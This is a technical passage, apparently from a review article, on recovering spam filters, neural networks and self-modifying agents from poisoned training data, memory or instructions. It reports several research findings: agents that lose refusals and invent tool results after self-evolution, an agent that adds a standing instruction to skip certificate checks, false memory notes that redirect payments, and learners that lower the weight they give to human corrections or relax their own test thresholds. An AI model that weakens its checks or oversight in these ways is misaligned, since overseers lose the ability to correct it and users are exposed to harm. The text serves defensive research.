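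KARMA has to compute many models, but this takes little computation with SpamBayes, the main filter in the tests, which can remove a message's effect by subtracting that message's words from its counts.

The tests covered 95 attacks on a training set of about 466,000 messages. In 45 attacks, simulated workers gave messages false labels, and in the other 50, the attacker sent spam stuffed with dictionary words. The attacks had cut the filter's accuracy to between 15% and 81%. KARMA found a median of 99.2% of the polluted messages and brought accuracy back to within one percentage point of the original. The median run took 6.2 times as long as training the filter, and the longest took 34 times as long.

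KARMA also flagged a median of 9.2% of the clean messages. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the administrator has to inspect only 3% of the training set when 1% of it is polluted. At the median rates, KARMA would flag about 42,000 clean messages and 4,600 polluted ones, together about 10% of the training set. Deleting the clean ones without inspection did little harm to accuracy in these tests, but a filter that learns from seven honest corrections per update needs most of them.

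The verified set contained roughly 5,000 to 15,000 messages, which a team labeling 500 a day could finish in 10 to 30 days. Engineers can start with fewer. In one attack, KARMA found 83.2% of the polluted data using a set with a tenth of the misclassified messages, and repeating the process three times with new reports raised this to 98.2%.

Tracing errors back to their causes can't find poisoned data that has not yet caused a reported error. The KARMA paper argues that the poisoned data left behind may do little harm. The focused attack on a competitor's bid is a counterexample, because the filter makes no visible mistake until it blocks the bid, which is the harm the attacker intended.

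For neural networks, researchers have tried influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if a training example had less weight. *Delta-Influence* (2024) applies them to poisoned data. Bourtoule and colleagues object that influence functions require second derivatives, which take a lot of computation, and that nobody knows how to use these functions to determine one example's effect on a deep network's parameters.

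### When some bad records remain

Replay restores a clean model only if engineers find all or nearly all of the bad records. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how many engineers need to find. They poisoned 1% of an image collection by adding a small white patch to 500 pictures and labelling them all as one class. A model trained on this collection assigns any picture with the patch to that class. They then tested each repair method with between 10% and 100% of the poisoned pictures identified.

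When fewer than 80% of the poisoned pictures had been identified, removing those and retraining from scratch brought no improvement, because the model relearned the same behavior from the hundred or so that remained. This fits the finding by Hillel and colleagues that the number of poisoned votes matters more than their share. Methods that continue training on the remaining data failed for the same reason.

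Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) did much better. For each parameter, it divides the strength of the parameter's effect on the loss for the known bad examples by the strength of its effect on the loss for the remaining data. It then shrinks the parameters with the highest ratios. SSD removed the effect of the patch when only 50 of the 500 poisoned pictures were known, but accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 90.5% to 81.6% on a dataset with ten classes and from 73.8% to 70.5% on one with 100. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) made the method less sensitive to outliers, which cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

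SSD failed completely when the attacker swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. Goel and colleagues found that no parameter's ratio reached 200 in this case, which suggests that SSD failed because the damage was spread over many parameters. With the patch, a few parameters had ratios as high as 800, so SSD could shrink those and leave the rest alone.

A spam filter could suffer either kind of damage. If an attacker teaches it that a rare code word marks good mail, engineers can reduce the weight of that word without affecting anything else. But the watch seller's reports also changed the baseline and the weight for links, both of which affect a large share of all mail.

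One result is more encouraging for spam filters, which also use two labels. Goel and colleagues found that a method called Scrub worked on medical scans with only two possible labels, even when few of the poisoned scans were known. Scrub pushes the model away from its current answers on the known bad examples, and with only two labels, moving away from the wrong answer means moving towards the right one. However, they tested Scrub on these scans only against a patch attack.

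### Sharded training

Engineers can also prepare for removal before anything goes wrong. Bourtoule and colleagues' SISA method divides the training data at random into separate shards and trains one model on each. The models vote on every answer. To remove one record, engineers retrain only the model whose shard contains it. SISA also divides each shard into slices, adds them to training one at a time, and saves the model before adding each one. Retraining can then start from the last state saved before the bad record was added, like a replay from a snapshot.

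With N records, S shards and K removals scattered at random, the expected number of records to retrain on, ignoring slices, is

N(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

With 20 shards, removing four records means retraining on about 19% of the data, and removing 100 means retraining on 99.4%, because the expected number of shards without a bad record is then 20 × 0.95^100, or about 0.1. Dividing the shards into slices doesn't avoid most of this retraining, because retraining has to start from the earliest bad record in each shard. Among 100 records scattered over a single ordered dataset, the earliest is on average about 1% of the way through.

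The experiments confirm that SISA suits a few removals. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, it was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for eight removals from a dataset of purchases, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 removals from a dataset of house numbers. The speed advantage disappeared above about three removals per shard. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on these simple tasks. On ImageNet, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 removals, and the right class was among the model's top five guesses 19 percentage points less often, because each model was trained on too few pictures of each class. Starting from a model already trained on public data reduced this kind of loss to about two points.

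Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA to handle people's requests that a company delete their data, and they explicitly exclude poisoning. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that their guarantee also assumes nobody chooses which data to remove by looking at the model. Engineers choose removals this way when they trace errors back to training data. The paper extends the guarantee to such cases by changing how data enter the shards.

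Shards protect better against poisoned data if engineers group the data by source. Bourtoule and colleagues similarly suggest putting the records that people are most likely to withdraw into the same shards. A mail provider could put all reports from accounts less than 30 days old into one shard. The watch seller would then control at most one vote in 20, and removing his reports would mean retraining one model. But when the service opens in Portugal, most honest reports on Portuguese mail would also go into that shard, and the other 19 models would outvote the one trained on it.

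### Subtracting the effect of a record

Approximate removal tries to avoid retraining by estimating how a bad record changed the parameters and reversing that change. The simplest version stores each record's parameter update and subtracts it later. This is exact for a filter that only counts words, because a message adds the same counts whatever came before it. Subtraction fails for gradient descent, where each gradient depends on the current parameters. After an attack, updates from good records start from parameters that the bad data have already changed, so they differ from the updates a clean model would have received.

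Suppose the best weight for "parcel" is 0.57 and one batch of false reports pushes the filter's weight down by 1.57, to −1.00. Each later update closes a tenth of the gap to the best weight. After 20 updates, the gap has shrunk to 1.57 × 0.9^20 = 0.19, and the weight is 0.38. If engineers then add back the full 1.57, the weight rises to 1.95, and a genuine delivery notice with no link gets a spam probability of 0.75 instead of the 0.43 it would get at the best weight. The correct adjustment is 0.19, because the later updates have already reversed the rest of the damage.

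More generally, if a bad record caused the step Δ(s) at update s, its remaining effect at update t is approximately

(I − ηH(t)) · … · (I − ηH(s+1)) · Δ(s)

where I is the identity matrix. H(k) is the Hessian of the loss at update k, a table of second derivatives that records how each part of the gradient changes when each parameter moves. In the "parcel" example, ηH is 0.1 at every step, so each factor is 0.9. For a neural network the Hessian is far too large to compute in full, and the approximation gets worse as the bad data move the parameters further.

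Some methods avoid tracing the sequence of training updates by assuming that training has finished at the lowest point of a simple loss. One Newton step, which uses the Hessian, can then estimate where that point would be without the removed data. Bourtoule and colleagues note that this works for simple models such as linear regression. An online learner fits the assumption poorly because it never finishes training.

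The clearest evidence that old updates can't simply be reused comes from federated learning, in which a server sends the current model to users' devices, and each device computes an update from its own data and sends back only the update. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) studied how the server can recover after it identifies malicious devices. Restarting training with only the honest devices would require them to compute every update again. When the server instead restarted the model and reapplied the honest devices' stored updates unchanged, the model's predictions were close to random guessing.

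FedRecover corrects each stored update for the difference between the old and new parameters:

ĝ = ḡ + H(ŵ − w̄)

Here ḡ is the update the device sent during the original training, w̄ and ŵ are the poisoned and recovered models at that point, and H is an estimate of the Hessian. Errors in this estimate accumulate, so the server still collects exact updates from the devices in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, and the last five rounds. It also collects an exact update whenever an estimated one looks abnormally large.

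In one test, 40 of 100 simulated devices taught a digit classifier to give a chosen answer whenever an image contained a trigger. The attack worked every time. After recovery, it worked 1% of the time and the classifier's error rate was 7%, the same as after complete retraining. The honest devices did 88% less work than in complete retraining because they computed exact updates in about 220 of 2,000 rounds. Training the poisoned model further on clean data took about 1,000 examples to get a comparable result, and the model was much less accurate when those examples differed from the original data.

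FedRecover also matched complete retraining in most tests where the server had missed up to half of the malicious devices. Goel and colleagues found retraining useless with that many bad examples left. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because these FedRecover tests used an attack that raises the overall error rate instead of planting a trigger, and some of the rules for combining updates ignore extreme values.

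The method's proof requires a loss with a single lowest point, but the losses of neural networks don't have one. The server also has to store every device's update from every round. A mail provider that holds the reports itself can recompute the exact gradients during a replay, so it gains less from estimating them.

### Whether approximate removal works on poison

The strongest evidence against approximate removal comes from Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They gave eight leading removal methods a fairly large computing budget and a complete list of the poisoned examples, which engineers rarely have in practice. They tested image classifiers and language models with attacks that planted triggers, caused errors on particular inputs or lowered overall accuracy. No method could undo every kind of attack, and a method that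 worked on one task could fail on another. Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that these methods currently offer little benefit over retraining.

They also developed a more sensitive test, which adds random noise to some training images and records it. The noise hardly affects accuracy but leaves a trace in the model, which they can detect by comparing the noise with the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. If removal has worked, the recorded noise should match this gradient no better than fresh noise does. Checking whether the model now does badly on the removed examples is not enough, because a filter that has properly forgotten an ordinary order confirmation should still classify it correctly after learning from thousands of similar ones.

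Later work has not overturned the result. *MUBox* (2025) assumed that engineers know all the poisoned examples and still found that the success of removal varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. One method, PGU, failed to preserve test accuracy when the number of falsely labelled images rose from 2,500 to 5,000. *Position* (2026), a paper on language models, argues that poison is harder to remove than memorised text because it is designed to change behaviour indirectly. A model can stop reproducing the poisoned examples but keep the behaviour it learned from them.

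*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) reports a more favourable case, using a model that summarises texts. Its method uses gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the parameters to increase the loss on the detected poison. The steps are a tenth of the size used in the model's original fine-tuning. Every ten steps, the method tests the model on 500 clean examples and restores the previous checkpoint if a standard quality score has fallen below 95% of its original value. With about 1,000 poisoned examples, the repair took 30–40 minutes on one graphics processor and lowered the score by less than 0.006. The score measures only summary quality on clean examples, so engineers need a separate test of whether the poisoning is gone.

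Gradient ascent on poisoned data needs limits because the loss on that data can grow indefinitely. The baseline in *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems* keeps the parameters close to those of the poisoned model, takes 300 ascent steps and then trains on clean data. *Hard to Forget* (2021) showed that malicious users can also interfere with the repair by submitting data designed to slow down approximate removal when they later ask for its deletion.

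A provider that can replay its spam filter's training data in a few hours has little reason to use approximate removal, except perhaps as a temporary measure. If it does use approximate removal, it should test whether the specific harm remains, for example by checking whether watch advertisements still reach the inbox.

### Genuine records from a faulty period

Even with every false report removed, the log differs from the one a working filter would have produced. As with the clinic's reminders, the faulty filter's decisions limited what users could correct. Suppose it sent 10,000 genuine delivery notices to the junk folder over three days, and users moved 100 of them back to the inbox. If the pipeline treats the other 9,900 as confirmed spam, replaying the log will teach the repaired filter the same mistake.

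Engineers therefore have to discard labels that the system inferred when users did not correct it. The remaining 100 corrections are genuine, but they come from people who check their junk folders, who may receive different mail from everyone else. The fault can also change which mail people are sent. If watch advertisements reached the inbox for three days, other sellers may have sent more of them.

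The KARMA experiments show that a model can learn badly from correct but unrepresentative records. Cao and colleagues trained new filters on the verified messages alone, which included all the misclassified messages but only a tenth of the correctly classified ones. Although every label was correct, accuracy stayed below 60%, which they attribute to the set representing misclassified mail well but ordinary mail badly. Adding the same messages to the polluted training set gave an accuracy below 70%.

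If engineers know how likely each message was to receive a label, they can reweight the records, much as Thomas and colleagues reweighted an old policy's decisions:

Σ ℓ(i)/q(i), summed over the labelled messages

where ℓ(i) is the loss on message i and q(i) is the probability that it received a label. If reviewers had checked a random 2% of the junk folder during the fault, they would have labelled about 200 of the 10,000 notices, and each would count 50 times. In the KARMA experiment, each correctly classified message would count ten times.

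Here too, reweighting can't help with messages that had no chance of a label, where q(i) is zero. A mail provider may be able to have reviewers label a random sample of the stored junk mail afterwards. A recommendation system can't do this for a video it never showed, because nobody can find out later how a user would have reacted that day. It has to show a few items at random while it is running, and log the probability of each choice and the version of the model that made it.

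## Agents that change their own memory, prompts, skills or weights

Spam filters and recommendation models learn by changing their parameters, also called weights. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching files or sending messages. It can also learn while the model's weights stay fixed, because the model's output depends on the text it receives as well as on its weights. If the program saves text today and adds it to the model's input tomorrow, the agent can behave differently tomorrow.

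Suppose a mail provider adds an agent that sorts messages, answers routine ones and pays invoices. It could learn in several ways:

- **Memory.** A patient tells the agent that her clinic's reminders are not spam. The agent stores a note, and a search retrieves it whenever the clinic writes.
- **Instructions.** After several complaints, the agent adds a line about appointment reminders to its system prompt.
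- **Skills and workflows.** The agent saves a program that reads an invoice and prepares the payment, or changes the order in which it carries out the steps of a task.
- **Weights.** The provider trains the model on records of the agent's work.

Agents can learn quickly through text. The four-feature spam filter needed three reports before it sent the parcel message to junk, but a note, true or false, can take full effect after one conversation. Gradient clipping limits how far one example moves a model's weights, but nothing comparable limits how much one sentence changes an agent's behavior. Adding "not" to an instruction can reverse it.

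Some of these kinds of change were in commercial use by late 2026. ChatGPT had a memory before April 2025, when OpenAI changed how GPT-4o used it, and Cursor has retrained its coding model on data from live use. The evidence on agents that rewrite their own instructions, skills or workflows comes mostly from benchmarks and simulations. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also surveys systems that revise their own update procedures, and its examples of these come from research.

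### What a rollback restores

Lonkar divides an agent's configuration into the model, the prompt, the memory, the tools, the logic that coordinates them, and the constraints on what the agent may do. Each part needs its own version history, because restoring one leaves the others unchanged.

| Kind of change | What to save with each version | What a rollback restores | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
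| Memory | Every entry, its source and date, deletions, the search index | What the agent can look up | Skills, instructions and decisions that relied on a bad entry |
| Instructions | The full text and the model version it was written for | The agent's standing rules | Notes the agent wrote under the bad rules |
| Skills and workflows | Code, the software it depends on, permissions, tests | The procedure | Files and accounts the procedure changed |
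| Weights | Parameters, base model, training data, decision thresholds | What the model learned in training | Notes and instructions adapted to the newer model |

Zou and Donz (2026), in *MMLA*, propose a design that stores learned numerical settings and memory separately, each with its own versions and rollback. A separate record lists which versions belong together. In a controlled test, their memory procedure handled all 300 held-out records correctly in each of three runs, but they call the complete design unvalidated. Rolling back memory alone makes sense when a bad note has affected only memory, but it is not enough if the provider has also trained the weights on the agent's work.

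### How self-changing agents go wrong

An agent can become less safe even when no one attacks it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open language model, before and after it learned from ordinary programming problems. One version learned by accumulating memories and another by revising its workflow. The tests measured how often each version refused requests for harmful code and how often such requests succeeded.

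| What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | Harmful requests that succeeded before | Harmful requests that succeeded after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 46.3% | 11.9% | 53.1% | 75.0% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The researchers conclude that the workflow changes did more damage than the memory changes. The success rates support this, rising 28.7 percentage points after the workflow changes and 21.9 after the memory changes, but refusals fell slightly further after the memory changes. Refusals may have fallen in both cases because a record of solved programming problems contains many examples of doing what the user asked and few of refusing.

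Only about 24 harmful test requests per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the fall in refusals from 46.3% to 11.9%, according to the formula for comparing two error rates. A developer who tests only programming ability would miss the decline.

The same researchers gave two models 30 tasks with broken tools and counted how often the models invented a result. After memory changes, the share of tasks with invented results rose from 63.3% to 73.3% for one model and from 60% to 70% for the other. Each rise is three tasks, so this result is only suggestive.

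Poisoning can also persist after its source is gone. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026) on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent edits both a second agent and its own method of improvement. Some test tasks used security certificates that no outside authority had signed, and the first agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks. This continued even after further improvement on clean tasks, presumably because nothing in those tasks penalised the instruction.

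Pu and colleagues cite a finding by Dong and colleagues (2025) that false entries in an agent's memory can redirect its later actions. The watch seller needed 50 accounts and an hour of false reports to get past the spam filter, but an attacker may need only one message to get an agent to store a false note. A provider therefore has to control which sources may write to memory. For example, the agent could store a stranger's claim as a quotation with the sender's name, and never as an instruction.

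### Removing what a false memory led to

Suppose a fraudulent message leads the mail agent to note that a supplier has a new bank account number. The agent copies the number into a monthly summary, saves a payment skill that uses it, and pays two invoices. If engineers delete only the note, the summary and the skill still contain the number. The agent may copy it from that summary into the next one, and if the original message is still in the mailbox, the agent may write the note again.

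To find everything that depends on the note, engineers need a record of where each item came from. Whenever the agent writes a note, edits an instruction or saves a skill, the system can store:

1. the message or user that prompted the change
2. the versions of the model and instructions in use
3. the identifiers of all the stored items in the model's input at the time.

Engineers can then follow the links forward from the false note, disable everything derived from it, and have the agent recreate the useful items without it. They also have to block the original message.

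These links include notes the model read but didn't rely on, so they flag too much. Suppose each new note draws on five existing ones chosen at random. If one note in a store of 100 is false, about 20 notes on average will descend from it by the time the store holds 200. If the agent reads 50 notes each time, almost every new note will descend from the false one, and the record will hardly narrow the search. Retrieving fewer notes per task makes later repairs easier, though the agent may miss something useful.

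### Pioneer Agent

Weight updates also depend on earlier ones if each starts from the last. Fastino Labs, a company that develops small language models, avoids this problem by starting every update from the original base model. Its system, which Atreja, White and colleagues (2026) describe in *Pioneer Agent*, uses one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to manage the retraining of a smaller one. Sonnet's own weights don't change. Since each version of the small model depends only on its base, its training data and its settings, engineers can return to an earlier version by restoring all three.

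When a model is already in use, Pioneer Agent works as follows:

1. It collects requests that a person or an automatic judge has marked as failures, groups them by cause and sets aside those that training can't fix.
2. It sends the deployed model new test requests to check that each weakness is real.
3. It builds a training set from corrected failures, similar-looking requests with different answers, and examples from the model's earlier training data.
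4. It trains two or three candidates and tests them on the failures and on requests that the old model got right.

A candidate passes the regression rule if it gives wrong answers to at most two of the requests that the old model got right. It must also meet this limit on the test set from the previous version. One passage in the paper gives a stricter rule, which rejects a candidate with two or more new errors. Atreja and colleagues chose a fixed count because a percentage would allow more new errors on a larger test set. But the rule is weak on a small test set. A candidate that breaks 1% of what used to work has about a 68% chance of passing a test on 198 requests. Losses within the limit can also add up over many updates, because the rule compares each candidate only with the previous version.

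The clearest rollback came in a test on CLINC150, a public dataset of requests labeled by what the user wants. The original model classified 2,546 of 2,999 requests correctly (84.9%). Pioneer Agent then trained a new version on 1,254 examples. The new version correctly classified 450 of the 453 requests the original had missed (99.3%) and 197 of 198 that the original had classified correctly. One of the three remaining failures had a wrong label. To fix the other two, the agent added 17 examples and retrained, but accuracy fell to 98.5%, so it went back to the version trained on 1,254 examples.

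The 84.9% refers to all requests and the 99.3% only to earlier failures, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The training set also included corrected versions of the failures the model was then tested on, so some of the gain may be memorisation. If the 98.5% covers the same 453 requests, the model answered four fewer correctly with the 17 examples, which could be chance. The rollback was still sensible, because the second version could have fixed at most two more genuine failures.

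In a second case, the original model for finding names in text marked far too many words as names. The agent switched to a larger model and raised the score threshold for marking a word as a name from the usual 0.5 to 0.99. A measure that penalizes both missed names and false ones rose from 0.345 to 0.810. To undo this update, engineers would have to restore both the old model and the old threshold.

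Atreja and colleagues also simulated seven deployments in which the share of harmful examples rose from 15% to 25% and then 40%. They compared Pioneer Agent with retraining on all the data, without filtering or rollback. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure accuracy, except on the two summary tasks, where they measure word overlap.

| Task and model | Agent, clean data only | Agent, best version | Unfiltered, clean data only | Unfiltered, final version |
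|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen | 75.9 | 81.2 | 71.6 | 64.7 |
| Mathematics, Llama | 27.8 | 34.8 | 19.8 | 14.5 |
| Science questions, Llama | 74.2 | 78.4 | 52.9 | 55.8 |
| Trivia, Llama | 73.5 | 76.1 | 34.0 | 33.1 |
| Programming, Qwen | 89.0 | 90.3 | 74.4 | 72.5 |
| News summaries, Qwen | 38.9 | 43.1 | 10.9 | 6.5 |
| Dialogue summaries, Qwen | 35.6 | 41.4 | 21.7 | 16.8 |

Between its first and final versions, unfiltered retraining lost at most 6.9 points, and it gained 2.9 on the science questions. The paper claims a loss of up to 43 points, but that figure is the final gap between unfiltered retraining and the agent on trivia, and 39.5 points of it existed before any harmful data arrived. Larger drops could occur between the first and final versions. On mathematics with Qwen, accuracy fell by 9 points, from 71.6% to 62.6%, after the first harmful data arrived, and then partly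 recovered. The agent's results could hardly fall, because it kept its previous version whenever a new one did worse.

A more controlled test on mathematics gave every example a correct answer. Pioneer Agent scored 72.2%, compared with 71.2% for training on clean data alone and about 64% for unfiltered training. The agent's lead over clean data was about six of the 572 test questions. Most of the benefit in this test therefore came from leaving out bad data, which simpler filters can also do if they recognise it.

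Pioneer Agent can also train a model from scratch, with no regression rule because there is no older version to protect. On eight such tasks, scores rose by 1.6 to 83.8 points. In one task, detecting spam text messages, adding spam examples made the model block legitimate messages, so the agent had to add legitimate messages that looked like spam.

### Failure records for robots

The limits on updates also need testing, because they can reject useful updates and accept harmful ones. *Learning from Runtime Feedback Through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports both problems in simulations with models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements of a robot arm. The robot had to pick up an object without touching protected items nearby.

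A separate teacher program had the location of everything and computed safer movements, which the system recorded but did not carry out. When the researchers let the teacher steer in 46 matched runs, it turned five failures into successes but eight successes into failures. Those eight runs supplied 88.9% of the failure records, so a robot trained on those records would have learned mostly from mistakes the teacher had caused.

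The failure bank stores records for training. It leaves out corrections made in the last 15 steps before the robot entered a danger zone or at any time afterwards. From failed runs, it keeps only corrections made more than 30 steps ahead. It also keeps successful movements that needed no correction, which help preserve what already works.

Each round trains a fresh adapter on top of the original model. The system accepts it only if

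L_new/L_base ≤ 1.10 and D ≤ 0.05

where L is the loss on held-out records and D is the average change in the robot's first movement, per coordinate. If an adapter fails, the system discards it but keeps its training records. Rejecting the update therefore doesn't remove bad records from later rounds.

| Training records | Number | Loss ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, teacher only observes | 3,657 | 0.972 | Accept |
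| First round, teacher steers | 5,099 | 1.137 | Reject |
| Second round alone | 2,878 | 1.111 | Reject |
| Both rounds, reduced to the same size | 2,878 | 1.008 | Accept |
| Both rounds, complete | 6,535 | 1.0065 | Accept |

The average success rate over ten tasks with stationary obstacles rose from 66.0% to 74.5% with one base model and from 47.5% to 54.4% with another. Unwanted contact also decreased.

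But the loss limit predicted success poorly. When Cui and colleagues turned it off, the rejected second-round adapter succeeded on 38.7% of runs on one hard task, and the accepted adapter of the same size succeeded on 41.3%. The difference was not significant. In a separate study with moving obstacles, a second-round adapter passed the loss limit with a ratio of 1.0985 but succeeded on only 70% of runs, compared with 86% for a first-round adapter trained equally long. The movement limit of 0.05 never affected a decision, because no recorded update came near it. The researchers describe both limits as practical guardrails and did not show that they predict harm.

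The improvement did not clearly carry over from stationary to moving obstacles. Across 36 matched starting positions, the updated robot did better in 6, worse in 3 and the same in 27. A split at least this uneven would occur about half the time by chance (p = 0.51), so this small test does not settle whether the update helped with moving obstacles.

### Actions that a rollback can't reverse

Lonkar points out that a rollback restores an agent's configuration but can't reverse what the agent has already done. A mail agent can move a message about an appointment back from the junk folder, but the patient may already have missed the appointment. The agent also can't recall an email someone has read, recover a deleted file without a backup or take back private information a stranger has seen.

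Restoring an agent's memory can cause it to repeat an action. If engineers restore yesterday's version, the agent loses its record of paying an invoice this morning and may pay it again. The log of external actions therefore has to stay outside the rollback, and the agent has to check it before acting.

Delay gives people time to notice a fault. Suppose the agent makes 200 payments a day and the provider holds each one for 24 hours. If engineers discover a fault within a day, they can cancel every payment it affected. If they take three days, 400 of the 600 payments will already have gone out. A longer hold would stop more of them but would also make legitimate payments late.

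An approval rule blocks an action until a person agrees to it. Reviewing all 200 daily payments at one minute each would take over three hours, and a tired reviewer may approve nearly everything. If the provider requires approval only for the largest 5%, the reviewer checks ten payments a day. A fraudster can split a large sum into small payments, so the rule also has to cover new payees and daily totals.

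A compensating action reduces the harm from something an agent has already done. The provider can ask for a refund, send a correction or replace a leaked password. A new password makes the old one useless, but a correction may never reach everyone who read the false message. Because compensation is often incomplete, a provider could restrict an agent to easily reversible actions after each change to its memory or skills until the new version passes its tests.

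### Learners that can change their own rules

An agent that can edit its update rule or its tests could weaken the safeguards meant to catch its mistakes. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that such a learner must remain "teachable", meaning that later corrections can still change how it behaves in general, and that testing its current behaviour is not enough.

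They give the example of a learner that responds to both task rewards and human corrections. Its update could be

Δθ = −η(g_task + w · g_correction)

where the two gradients come from the task and from the corrections, and w is the weight on corrections. Suppose w starts at 1 and every change the learner makes to its own rule lowers it by 1%. After 288 changes, w is 0.055, so the same correction moves the model about a twentieth as far. The learner may still do well on its tasks, and no single change looks serious. It doesn't have to be hostile for this to happen. Corrections sometimes lower the task reward, so a process that favours high rewards can favour changes that make the learner ignore them.

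There is a good case for treating self-modification as ordinary continual learning. The optimizer Adagrad already adjusts its own step sizes. Neural networks can also lose their ability to learn from new data after long training, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this loss of plasticity happens in models that can't edit themselves. On this view, the update rule is one more component to test and save. If the learner stops responding to corrections, engineers can restore an earlier version.

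Wang and colleagues reply that a self-modifying learner can itself cause the loss, gain reward by doing so and make later losses more likely. They support this with theory and a small artificial experiment, and don't claim to have validated it on deployed systems. They also warn of a point beyond which more feedback may not restore the ability to learn. A copy saved before that point could still learn, so engineers could restore it if they noticed the problem and the agent had not altered the copy.

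Whether ordinary methods are enough therefore depends on what the agent can edit. Pu and colleagues warn that oversight can fail if a system may change its own audit or rollback procedures. Lonkar notes that even a new prompt or output format can affect the evidence used to judge later versions. Engineers can keep the tests, acceptance rules, action logs, snapshots and permissions under an account that the agent can't write to. The agent may propose changes, but a person has to make them. Lonkar advises against relying on a learned classifier alone for requirements that must never fail, such as limits on tools and network access.

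Engineers also need to test how well the agent learns. They could train a copy of it on a fixed set of corrections, count how many related cases it then gets right, and compare that count with an earlier version's. Wang and colleagues propose tests like this and suggest reserving part of the model's capacity for future corrections.

A system that doesn't edit its own code can still have some control over its tests. Pioneer Agent normally needs a score of 0.96 to stop training and propose a model for release, but it may lower that target if it decides that training can't fix the remaining failures. That decision may be right, as with the wrongly labelled request in CLINC150, but it means the agent chooses both what to train and what score is good enough. A rule set outside the agent could let it recommend a lower target but require a person to approve the change.
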